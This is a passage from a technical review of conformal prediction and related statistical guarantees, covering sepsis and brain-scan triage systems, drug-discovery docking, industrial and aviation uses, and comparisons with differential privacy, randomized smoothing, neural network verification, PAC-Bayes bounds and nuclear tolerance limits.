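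That comparison leaves out the abnormal scans that were not placed in the high-risk group. The 233 false positives made up 45% of the scans that the single threshold marked as abnormal, and the 8 made up 5% of the high-risk group. This implies that the single threshold correctly identified about 285 abnormal scans, while the high-risk group contained only about 150. The remaining abnormal scans must have gone into the other two groups. A hospital that uses triage to decide which scans to read first would need to know how many abnormal scans ended up in the low-risk group.

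The results also depended on the quality of the labels. For the large collection, the developers extracted diagnoses from routine radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. They also tested the method on 827 scans that another senior neuroradiologist had examined closely. On these, the high-risk group met its target but the low-risk group did not. The developers attribute this to abnormalities missed in routine reports, which caused some abnormal scans to be counted as normal in the calibration data. A guarantee calibrated on such labels limits how often the method disagrees with the reports, which may differ from how often it misses disease.

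Conformal triage can adapt to a new hospital only if that hospital supplies representative labelled scans for calibration. This matters because a rule's performance can change from one set of scans to another. An older rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand had a positive predictive value of 92% on the 827 scans but only 70% on the larger collection.

The developers describe their work as the first deployment of this kind of method in medicine, meaning that they applied it to consecutive scans from routine practice, most of which had not been carefully curated. They used past scans, and they don't report that radiologists used the groups to set priorities or that the hospital discharged anyone because of the groups.

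### How COMPOSER rejects unfamiliar data

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment helps, but many warning systems produce so many false alarms that staff stop trusting them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed COMPOSER to reduce false alarms by withholding a prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar. They developed and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from UCSD and Emory University Hospital. Every hour, the system does the following:

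1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to older measurements.
2. The conformal module compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic examples and one of non-septic examples.
3. For each reference set, the module computes a conformal p-value, which is low if the patient's list is unlike the examples in the set. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, the module labels the case *indeterminate* and the system makes no prediction.
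4. Otherwise, another network estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours, and the system raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold.

Suppose a patient's p-values are 0.03 for the septic set and 0.20 for the non-septic set. The case passes because one p-value is above 0.05. An ordinary conformal classifier would return a prediction set containing only "non-septic", but COMPOSER uses the second network's output instead, so the patient could still trigger an alarm. In effect, COMPOSER uses conformal prediction only to find the cases that would get an empty prediction set.

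The module rejected roughly 20% of non-septic hourly records and 8% of septic ones. The rates were higher in intensive care than in emergency departments:

| Setting | Non-septic records rejected | Septic records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

These rates are well above the 5% the threshold might suggest. If the reference examples were a random sample of patients kept out of training, the rank argument would limit rejections to about 5% in each class. But Shashikumar and colleagues selected them from the training data, considering how complete the records were and how well the model predicted them, and giving priority to catching sepsis. The 0.05 threshold is therefore a tuning choice and does not guarantee an error rate.

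Rejection could be dangerous if it hid septic patients from the system for their whole stay, but this seems to have been rare. In the median cohort, the module rejected every septic hourly record for 1.1% of septic patients.

In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. However, the reported share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If the false alarm rate and the share of correct alarms were based on the same count, correct alarms must have fallen almost as sharply as false ones. That is hard to reconcile with thresholds meant to catch about 80% of septic records in both systems, so the two measures probably count alarms differently. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of older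 measurements, so even a real reduction in false alarms can't be attributed entirely to the conformal module.

### The before-and-after study at UCSD

COMPOSER went live in two UCSD emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When it raised an alarm, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw a warning with the main reasons for it. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

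*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The study used a statistical model of the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER. The model allowed for season, patient volume, age, other illnesses, COVID-19 infection and the severity of organ damage.

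| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER (95% interval) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Change in organ-failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.6–3.8) | 3.56 |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, or about 22 more survivors over five months. The reduction was statistically significant at one hospital, which serves many patients with limited access to care, but there was no significant change at the other, a specialist academic centre.

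More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could easily occur by chance with this number of patients. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But if the model overestimated the winter effect, it also overestimated the benefit of COMPOSER.

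The system could also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alarm might lead doctors to order both for patients who were less ill. Counting these patients would lower average mortality even if treatment did not improve. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though winter infections could explain this. Measures of illness at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods, which suggests that any such effect was small.

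The staff's responses are some evidence of a real benefit. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alarms a month, and nurses dismissed only about 6% of alarms without choosing a reply. They said they would notify a doctor for more than half of the alarms, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. However, nurses may have given this reply mainly for patients who were obviously ill, so the alarms did not necessarily cause the faster treatment.

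Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomization can't establish cause. Both departments adopted COMPOSER at once, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The hospital also spent about six months training staff and testing the system in silent mode, and the extra attention to sepsis may itself have improved care. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. This omission could be substantial, because only about 20% of the system's positive predictions in the emergency department were correct in earlier tests.

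The study also didn't test the conformal module separately. COMPOSER without it might have saved as many patients, or might have produced so many false alarms that nurses ignored them. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with or without the module, with both versions set to detect the same share of sepsis cases.

The module also doesn't guarantee coverage of the diagnosis. Its developers chose the alarm threshold to detect 80% of cases in past data, which is an ordinary performance measurement. A hospital that wanted a guarantee could calibrate the threshold on a separate sample of septic patients, using the method for individual classes. It would have to account for the hourly predictions, because 80% detection per hour isn't the same as 80% detection per patient.

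The UCSD team's monitoring is worth copying even without such a guarantee. A dashboard tracks the typical value of every input, and every two weeks the team checks the system's sensitivity and the share of its alarms that are correct. The team also specified in advance how far performance could fall before the model needed retraining, and by the time of the study performance had not fallen that far.

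### A successor with a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER to use doctors' notes. The new system, COMPOSER-LLM, still raises an alarm if the risk score is at least 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation then ranks these conditions by probability. The system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the five most likely and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

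The researchers ran the system in silent mode in the same two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024. Among 754 patient visits, COMPOSER and COMPOSER-LLM both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. The share of alarms that were correct was 25.1% for COMPOSER and 58.2% for COMPOSER-LLM.

This improvement may be overstated because of how the study counted alarms. An alarm for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. False alarms could therefore go uncounted when sepsis ranked second to fifth. The study also included only visits by patients whose risk score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the figures don't describe all emergency department patients.

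Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Some of these alarms might therefore have been useful, though both doctors co-wrote the study. The nurses and doctors treating the patients never saw the alarms, so the test can't show an effect on treatment or survival. The conformal module plays the same role as in the original system. The range of uncertain scores, from 0.5 to 0.75, has no coverage guarantee.

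### What regulators look for

There is no clear evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or other medical regulators require a conformal coverage guarantee, or that any manufacturer states one for an authorized device. None of the studies above describes either. Manufacturers might still use conformal methods in authorized products without disclosing it, because they keep many technical details confidential.

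The 2021 paper on COMPOSER explains that the FDA considers both false positives and false negatives when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Marginal coverage doesn't distinguish between the two, so it doesn't directly measure either.

A manufacturer could make the guarantee more relevant by calibrating each class separately, which would limit how often a patient with the disease gets a set that omits it. The application would also have to report how many patients get an uncertain result and what should happen to them. The manufacturer could also use the predictive values in conformal triage, whose developers suggest that regulators could use the method in guidelines for validating models.

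Recalibrating an authorized device gives it a new threshold, which changes how it behaves. A developer can specify in advance what it may change and how, in what the FDA calls a *predetermined change control plan*. UCSD's plan for retraining COMPOSER is an example. A plan for a conformal system could state how many new cases each recalibration requires, which patients those cases must represent and what results the new threshold must achieve in an independent audit before it goes into use.

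## Adoption in industrial machine learning

Companies rarely have to disclose how their models work, so nobody knows how many of them use conformal prediction. The available evidence is indirect:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | Interest among developers | Automated reinstallations inflate the count, and companies that write the few lines of code themselves don't appear in it |
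| Papers with company authors | That a company paid for research | Whether anyone used the result |
| Published case studies | How the method performs on a company's own data | Failures that nobody published, and performance on future data |
| Statements that a system is in production | Actual use | Companies that keep their methods secret |

Most of the evidence below comes from research papers and case studies on past data. It probably misses some real use, but it can also lead readers to mistake an experiment for a working product.

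### Drug discovery

Chemists were early users of conformal prediction. The blog post *Conformal Prediction In Drug Discovery* says that Norinder and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure. These models are reliable only for molecules similar to their training data. According to the post, regulators and industry guidelines often require developers to state where a model applies and how certain its predictions are, and conformal prediction offered a formal way to do so.

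Class-wise calibration suits screening data because very few molecules affect any given protein. Nguyen's *Performance of MICP 10 targets* lists 459,914 compounds for the protein CFTR, of which only 1,166 (0.25%) are active. A single threshold for both classes could miss every active compound and still give overall coverage above 99%, so Nguyen calibrates each class separately, a method called Mondrian calibration.

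A finite threshold for a 90% coverage target requires at least nine active compounds for calibration, but a random sample of 1,000 compounds from the CFTR data would contain only two or three. Finding nine would take about 3,550 random compounds on average.

### Choosing which molecules to dock

A *docking* program estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. Suppliers now offer billions of molecules that they can make to order, too many to dock one by one. Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, used a conformal classifier to choose which ones to dock. The team included two researchers from Enamine, the company whose catalogue they screened. Their method works as follows:

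1. Dock one million molecules from a random sample of the library, and label the best-scoring 1% "active" and the rest "inactive".
2. Train five classifiers on 80% of these molecules, and use the other 20% for class-wise calibration.
3. For every other molecule in the library, compute a conformal p-value for each label with each classifier, and take the medians.
4. Keep the molecules whose prediction set contains only "active", and dock the ones with the largest difference between the two p-values.

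Here are the results for the D2 dopamine receptor, a target for drugs against Parkinson's disease, with a miscoverage level of 0.5% for each class:

| Stage | Molecules |
|---|---|
| In the library | 3.5 billion |
| Predicted active | 24 million |
| Docked | 5 million |
| Docked, with a score good enough for the "active" label | About 2.45 million (49%) |
| Tested in the laboratory | 31 |
| Confirmed to bind to the receptor | 2 |

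A random sample would have contained 1% "active" molecules, so the classifier raised their share in the docked group 49-fold. Training and prediction took about 2,500 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), and docking took 10,344. At the same rate, docking the whole library would have taken about 7.3 million core-hours. Luttens and colleagues report a 568-fold reduction in computing time in the body of the paper but more than 1,000-fold in the abstract. The larger figure would fit a version that docks only one million molecules, which would give a reduction of about 1,600-fold by the same calculation.

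The conformal guarantee limits the docking wasted on inactive molecules. The prediction set should leave out the label "inactive" for at most about 0.5% of inactive molecules, so the predicted actives should include no more than about 17.5 million of them. These limits are approximate because the method takes medians over five classifiers, but error rates in the benchmark tests were close to their targets.

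However, the guarantee doesn't limit how many good molecules the screen misses. If an active molecule gets a set with both labels, it counts as covered, but the researchers don't dock it. About 35 million molecules in the library should have scores in the top 1%, and the screen docked only about 7% of them. This may not matter to a drug company, as long as the screen finds enough of the very best molecules. Luttens and colleagues checked this on 235 million molecules with known docking scores. At a miscoverage level of 1%, the classifier selected about 3 million molecules for each of two receptors. These included 80% of the 10,000 best-scoring molecules for one receptor and 64% for the other.

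A good docking score also doesn't mean that a molecule will bind. Of the molecules tested, 2 in 31 bound, a share similar to that in earlier screens of smaller libraries. Luttens and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of docking is now part of what limits these screens. In a second screen, they looked for molecules that bind to both the D2 receptor and another target for Parkinson's disease. Of the 45 they had made and tested, one bound to both, but weakly.

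Molecular docking suits conformal prediction unusually well. Researchers can draw calibration molecules at random from the library they want to screen, so exchangeability holds by design. They can also run the docking program to label as many of these molecules as computing time allows. Few industrial problems allow either random sampling from the target population or labelling on demand.

### Shipping containers and plastic parts

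Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of chainsaws and robotic lawnmowers, tested conformal prediction on two of its own problems. Uddin and Löfström (2023) write in *Applications of Conformal Regression on Real-world Industrial Use Cases* that such industrial applications are rare and that most publications use popular open data sets. Uddin worked at Husqvarna's AI lab.

The first problem was to predict how many shipping containers the company would need each week on a route from Asia, at least four weeks ahead. The data covered 2017 to 2021, which included the pandemic. Intervals from EnbPI with a 99% target contained the true demand in only 80% of cases, or 90% when the software updated the errors with new observations. In a second package, only one of the eight methods roughly reached its 90% target, and it also gave the widest intervals. Uddin and Löfström couldn't tell whether this method had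 dealt with the changing data or succeeded by chance.

The second problem was to predict the weight of a plastic part for a lawnmower from 15 machine measurements, such as melt temperature and injection pressure. The data covered 3,438 production cycles, 516 of them for testing, and all the methods had valid coverage at a 95% target. But the weight may vary by only about 0.29%, and Uddin and Löfström couldn't say whether the intervals were narrow enough to detect a bad part. The factory would first have to run more experiments to set precise limits.

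Both studies were experiments on past data. At the time, Husqvarna's staff ordered containers based on historical figures and discussions between the sales and logistics teams, without a machine learning system.

### Railway signals and runways

Transport companies have used conformal prediction to study object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image. In 2023 Léo Andéol and colleagues applied it and conformal risk control to detecting railway signals. Later, while affiliated with the French railway company SNCF, Andéol worked with Airbus researchers on a runway detector.

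Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, consider a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image around it, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The crop must contain the whole runway, because cutting off part of it may remove corners, and the calculated position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners.

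The method measures how far the true runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box in the calibration images. It then calculates a separate threshold for each side and uses it to move that side outwards. All four sides have to be right, so each gets a quarter of the permitted misses, which is 7.5% of cases for a 70% target. In one version, the average adjustments were 11.8 pixels on the left, 5.8 at the top, 8.9 on the right and 8.5 at the bottom.

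The original detector scored 96.9% on the standard measure of accuracy, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true boxes. It scored only 0.8% when a box also had to contain the whole runway, and the small adjustments to the boxes raised that score to 56.9%. Coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1% across the four versions tested, above the target partly because dividing the allowed misses among a box's four sides is conservative.

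A 70% target is far too low for landing an aircraft, and raising it would take much more data. At 99.9%, each side of a box could miss in only 0.025% of cases, so a finite threshold would need at least 3,999 calibration cases, but the whole test collection had 2,315 images. The reported coverage also describes only boxes that the researchers could match to a runway, so it excludes runways that the detector missed. The test images were partly synthetic, and coverage on the real images alone could be lower.

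Zouzou and colleagues hope such guarantees will help with certification but don't report that any authority has accepted one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on two levels of machine learning applications. The higher level includes systems that EASA describes as making decisions automatically under human oversight. The agency says more research is needed to find practical ways to meet some of its objectives.

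A two-year project for EASA, with a consortium that included Airbus Protect, looked for methods to address questions such as whether the data are representative and whether developers can guarantee that a model will generalize to new data, according to the agency's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*. A coverage guarantee could provide some evidence of generalization, but only if the calibration images represent the airports and weather the aircraft will encounter and the cameras it will use.

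### Who takes part in the field's symposium

COPA, the field's annual symposium on conformal and probabilistic prediction, met in September 2026 at Mölnlycke Health Care, a Swedish company that makes wound-care products. Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Call for Papers: COPA 2026*, presented the location as a chance to connect theory with practice and encouraged papers on health care and safety-critical applications.

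The papers appear in *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (*Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, 2026). Many are theoretical, but several use industrial data or address an industrial problem:

| Field | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Forecasting the acidity of a plant's wastewater ten minutes ahead | Adaptive methods came close to 90% coverage, while fixed intervals fell short |
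| Cars | Predicting future positions in driving data from Renault | Coverage met its target with smaller regions than the other methods |
| Trucks | Detecting changed conditions from accelerometer data, without labels | Alarms for unfamiliar fleet data but not for harmless changes |
| Mobile networks | Choosing how to encode 5G signals while keeping errors below 10% | The error limit held on real recordings |
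| Wound care | Shortening the list of options when staff document a wound | A working method, with time savings still only a possibility |

Researchers thus have access to data from industries beyond power tools. But using a company's data doesn't mean that the company uses the method. The wastewater study, for example, ran offline on historical measurements. Finance appears less often. *Venn Predictive Decision-Making* includes credit assessment as a simple application, alongside classifying mushrooms.

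### Software

General-purpose packages now cover most of the methods described so far:

| Package | Main uses |
|---|---|
| crepes | Intervals and complete probability distributions for numerical answers, with optional calibration by group |
| MAPIE | Prediction sets and intervals for models in the scikit-learn format, time series and risk control |
| PUNCC | General conformal prediction, including the runway boxes |
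| Fortuna | Measuring uncertainty, from Amazon's cloud-computing division |
| nonconform | Detecting anomalies with conformal p-values |
| MuLaConf | Cases that can have several correct labels |

Uddin and Löfström used MAPIE and crepes at Husqvarna. They found MAPIE more practical for time series, while crepes made it easier to see the whole distribution of likely values. They complained that most packages came from academic projects and lacked tutorials for engineers and features such as adjustments for holidays. General forecasting libraries now offer conformal intervals too, so a shortage of software seems to explain slow uptake less well than it did in 2023.

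Software can still give a false sense of security. Some generative models produce a prediction in many small steps, and engineers may use fewer steps to make the product faster. *No Free Lunch in Few-Step Flow Matching for Conformal Prediction* reports that going from 50 steps to one after calibration reduced coverage from 90% to 48%, and to 11% on the hardest task, without any error message. Calibrating with one step would have preserved the guarantee, though with larger sets.

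Published code can also be wrong. *Max-Rank* is an alternative to dividing the permitted misses equally among several outputs, such as the four sides of a box. *Corrected Max-Rank for Finite-Sample Conformal Prediction* shows that the original implementation chose a threshold one rank too low, so it could miss more often than intended, especially with few calibration cases. A company can catch such mistakes by running the code on simulated data with known answers before using it on real cases.

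### Why uptake is slow

A lack of fresh labels is probably the biggest obstacle to adoption. Companies often want a prediction because the true answer is expensive or arrives late, which also makes calibration cases scarce. The container data began as 838 shipping dates, and combining them by week and selecting one route left fewer cases. Uddin and Löfström name scarce and poor-quality data as the main barriers to advanced analytics in industry generally, and conformal prediction adds to the scarcity because some cases must be held back for calibration.

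Drift is a serious problem mainly when labels are slow to arrive. In the wastewater study, conditions changed so much that neither fixed intervals nor weights for covariate shift could maintain coverage. Adaptive methods could maintain it because a sensor measured the true acidity ten minutes after each forecast.

Maintenance also costs money. *Conformal Repair on a Budget* proposes trying the cheapest remedy first and stopping when coverage and interval width are both acceptable. In simulations with a linear model, recalibration or a simple correction was often enough. But when the data had become much noisier, even retraining couldn't restore coverage without making the intervals too wide.

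Even valid intervals may be of little use if they don't change a company's decisions. *When Is Conformal Coverage Free?* calculates how much uncertainty it takes to change a decision. Accounting for the conformal sets changed the route about half the time on a dense city map, but it never changed the choice of which power stations to run. A grid operator would therefore gain a record of the uncertainty but no better decisions, which makes the extra work harder to justify. In their work on containers, Uddin and Löfström similarly suggest that a warning of an abnormal week might be more useful than an interval for every week, because unusual disruptions cost the most.

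Companies may also have methods that already work well enough. *Generating Uncertainty Sets Using Conformal Prediction for Robust Optimization in Minimum Cost Flow* compared conformal sets with traditional ones for planning flows through a network whose costs are uncertain. The conformal sets performed about as well overall but not consistently better, so a company with a working system would have little reason to switch.

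Companies may not use conformal prediction because no customer or regulator asks for it, but this explanation is harder to test. Drug discovery offers some support, since developers there had to describe the limits of their models and adopted the method early. But they also had large data sets and cheap computer-generated labels, which could explain the early adoption equally well. Aviation could provide a better test. If EASA accepted a coverage guarantee as part of the evidence for a system, manufacturers would have a reason to pay for the thousands of labelled images that a strict target requires.

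## Choosing between conformal prediction and other guarantees

Several other methods also come with a mathematical guarantee, but most guarantee something different from conformal prediction, so an engineer can rarely replace one with another. Comparing them still helps engineers match a guarantee to the risk at hand and understand why some guarantees reach everyday use while others stay in research papers.

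### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's record can affect what an organization publishes. Suppose two data sets, D and D′, differ only in one person's record, and M is the randomized procedure that produces the published figures. For every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one person's record can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely.

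A statistician can publish the number of people in a town who have diabetes after adding noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from its centre. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most one, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people.

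This proof makes no assumption about the people in the town or how their data arose. The statistician draws the noise, so a change in the population cannot break the guarantee. Conformal prediction, by contrast, depends on future cases resembling past ones, which nobody controls. This difference probably helped differential privacy spread. Mistakes are still possible, because a software error may make the noise too small, and the values of ε add up when an organization publishes several results about the same people.

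Companies can add the noise before the data leave a user's device. Suppose each phone reports a yes-or-no setting truthfully with probability 3/4 and reports the opposite with probability 1/4. This gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of phones report "yes", the company estimates the true share as (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%. It needs between four and five times as many phones for an equally precise estimate as it would without the noise. Google's Chrome browser began collecting usage statistics with a more elaborate version of this method in 2014, and Apple's devices did so in 2016.

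NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed successfully. In March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), its final guidance for organizations that have to judge a supplier's privacy claims. The guide lists common "privacy hazards" that arise when developers implement the mathematics. Buyers of conformal prediction software have no equally prominent official guide.

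### The 2020 census and the 2026 ban

The best-documented public use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau added noise to the detailed data used for drawing voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) gives the total ε for the detailed data as 19.61, with 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formal worst-case limit rules out very little. The report notes that the actual protection at such high values is harder to know.

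In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Ted, a privacy researcher and consultant, explains that the Census Bureau chose differential privacy mainly to prevent an attack on confidential records, rather than for the strength of its theorem. The Bureau had found that it could reconstruct individual records, which federal law requires it to keep confidential, from statistics protected by its older method of swapping data between records. Of the options that prevented this attack, differential privacy kept the statistics most useful. It also let the Bureau publish its code, whereas the swapping method had to stay confidential (Census Bureau, 2021).

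The method has since lost its official support. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion" in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The agencies must instead publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The order gives no reason, but officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026).

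Published 2020 data remain unchanged, and the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) sets out a gradual change for the American Community Survey, ending in 2029. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the first results from the 2025 survey came out six weeks late. Critics expect worse problems than that delay. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the adoption of differential privacy, says in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Abowd is defending his own system, and data users had real complaints about noisy figures for small areas, but coarsening also removes detail about those areas.

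### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* makes a classifier whose answer provably stays the same under any change to the input below a calculated size. The developer adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p (above one half), then no change shorter than

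σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the probability below it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. If a change is spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius allows each value to move by less than half of one brightness step (out of 255). A yellowish tint that lowers the blue value of every pixel by 10 steps moves the image a distance of 8.8, far beyond the radius. The method therefore protects against tiny changes chosen to fool the classifier, but not against the changes in images that come with a new scanner.

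The developer must estimate p, typically from thousands of noisy copies of each photograph, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong and every prediction takes thousands of times more computation. Accuracy also falls, because the classifier has to recognize noisy images. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved this radius in 2019, could certify the right answer for 49% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5. Smoothing appears mainly in research, and there is no well-documented product that relies on it.

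### Formal verification of neural networks

*Formal verification* proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a region, or finds an input that fails it. A typical condition is that a classifier gives the same label to all images within a certain distance of a test image, or that a collision-avoidance system never advises a turn towards another aircraft. The proof requires no data and no assumption about how often each input occurs.

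A verifier usually starts by calculating bounds on each unit of the network. For example, a developer might want to prove that y is never negative in a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one hidden unit h = max(0, x) and output y = h − x. The hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so treating h and x separately gives only y ≥ −1, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, h = x and y = 0. If x is negative, h = 0 and y = −x, which is positive. Since y is not negative in either case, the proof is complete.

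Each unit that can switch between zero and a positive value may have to be split into two cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion combinations. The best tools avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter bounds.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest between such tools. Eleven teams took part, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on a graphics processor with the splitting method above. The networks tested range from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 300 hidden units each, to the image classifier VGG-16, whose standard version has about 138 million parameters. The tools may not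 be able to prove every property of these networks, and a proof about a large image classifier usually covers only a small region around one photograph.

The organizers often don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input. Many algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that in borderline cases the result can depend on the software that runs the network.

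Neural network verification is still described as an open problem. EASA has studied formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace, but there is no clear public example of an authority approving an aircraft system because of a formal proof about a neural network.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A *PAC-Bayes bound* gives an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases, using only its training data. The developer first chooses a *prior*, P, a distribution over possible models, without looking at the data. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the bound applies to a model drawn at random from Q. For n independent training cases and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

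average error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far training has moved Q from P. With 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05, a divergence of 500 and a training error of 2%, the limit is about 18%. If the divergence were 20,000, the limit would be above 100%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*, because every model satisfies it.

Bounds for large models are usually vacuous because the models have so many parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits each, has 2 to the power of 14 billion possible settings. With a prior that treats all settings equally, choosing one gives a divergence of about 9.7 billion, so the bound would be vacuous with fewer than roughly 5 billion independent cases.

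Researchers have reduced this problem by compressing models and choosing better priors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress from a three-layer network for handwritten digits in 2017 to the language model LLaMA 2. But many of the earlier bounds apply to a network with randomly drawn weights, and the LLaMA 2 result applies to a version compressed to 2 bits per parameter, so neither kind of bound necessarily holds for the original model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead uses a stand-in model (a surrogate) that is easier to certify. In general, if a surrogate is wrong in at most 10% of cases and disagrees with the original in at most 3%, the original is wrong in at most 13%.

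Bounds are tighter when developers tune only a small part of the system, such as a prompt. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a divergence of 216 if the prior gives all prompts equal probability. With 1,000 cases, the formula then adds 33 percentage points to the training error. If a better prior gives each chosen token a probability of 1 in 50, the formula adds only 21 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) develops the general idea of using more informative priors.

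Two papers from 2026 extend this work to newer uses of language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* considers models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* considers models that grade other outputs.

For a product, a separate test set is usually a much better choice than a PAC-Bayes bound. If a model makes 20 errors on 1,000 fresh cases, the exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2.9%, however many parameters it has. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful for understanding why models generalize, or when there is too little data to set any aside. There seems to be no documented case of a company or regulator releasing a model because of a PAC-Bayes bound.

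### Tolerance limits in nuclear safety

The 59-case tolerance limit has a long record in nuclear safety analysis. It gives a value that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of possible results will not exceed. Engineers use it to study accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water:

1. Specify a probability distribution for each uncertain input, such as the size of the pipe break or the heat the fuel still produces.
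2. Draw a value for every input at random and run the accident simulation.
3. Repeat this until there are 59 independent runs.
4. Compare the highest temperature of the fuel's metal cladding in any run with the legal limit, which is 1,204 °C in the United States.

Bounding several quantities together requires more runs. A Westinghouse method that US regulators approved in 2004 uses 124 runs to bound one temperature and two measures of oxidation.

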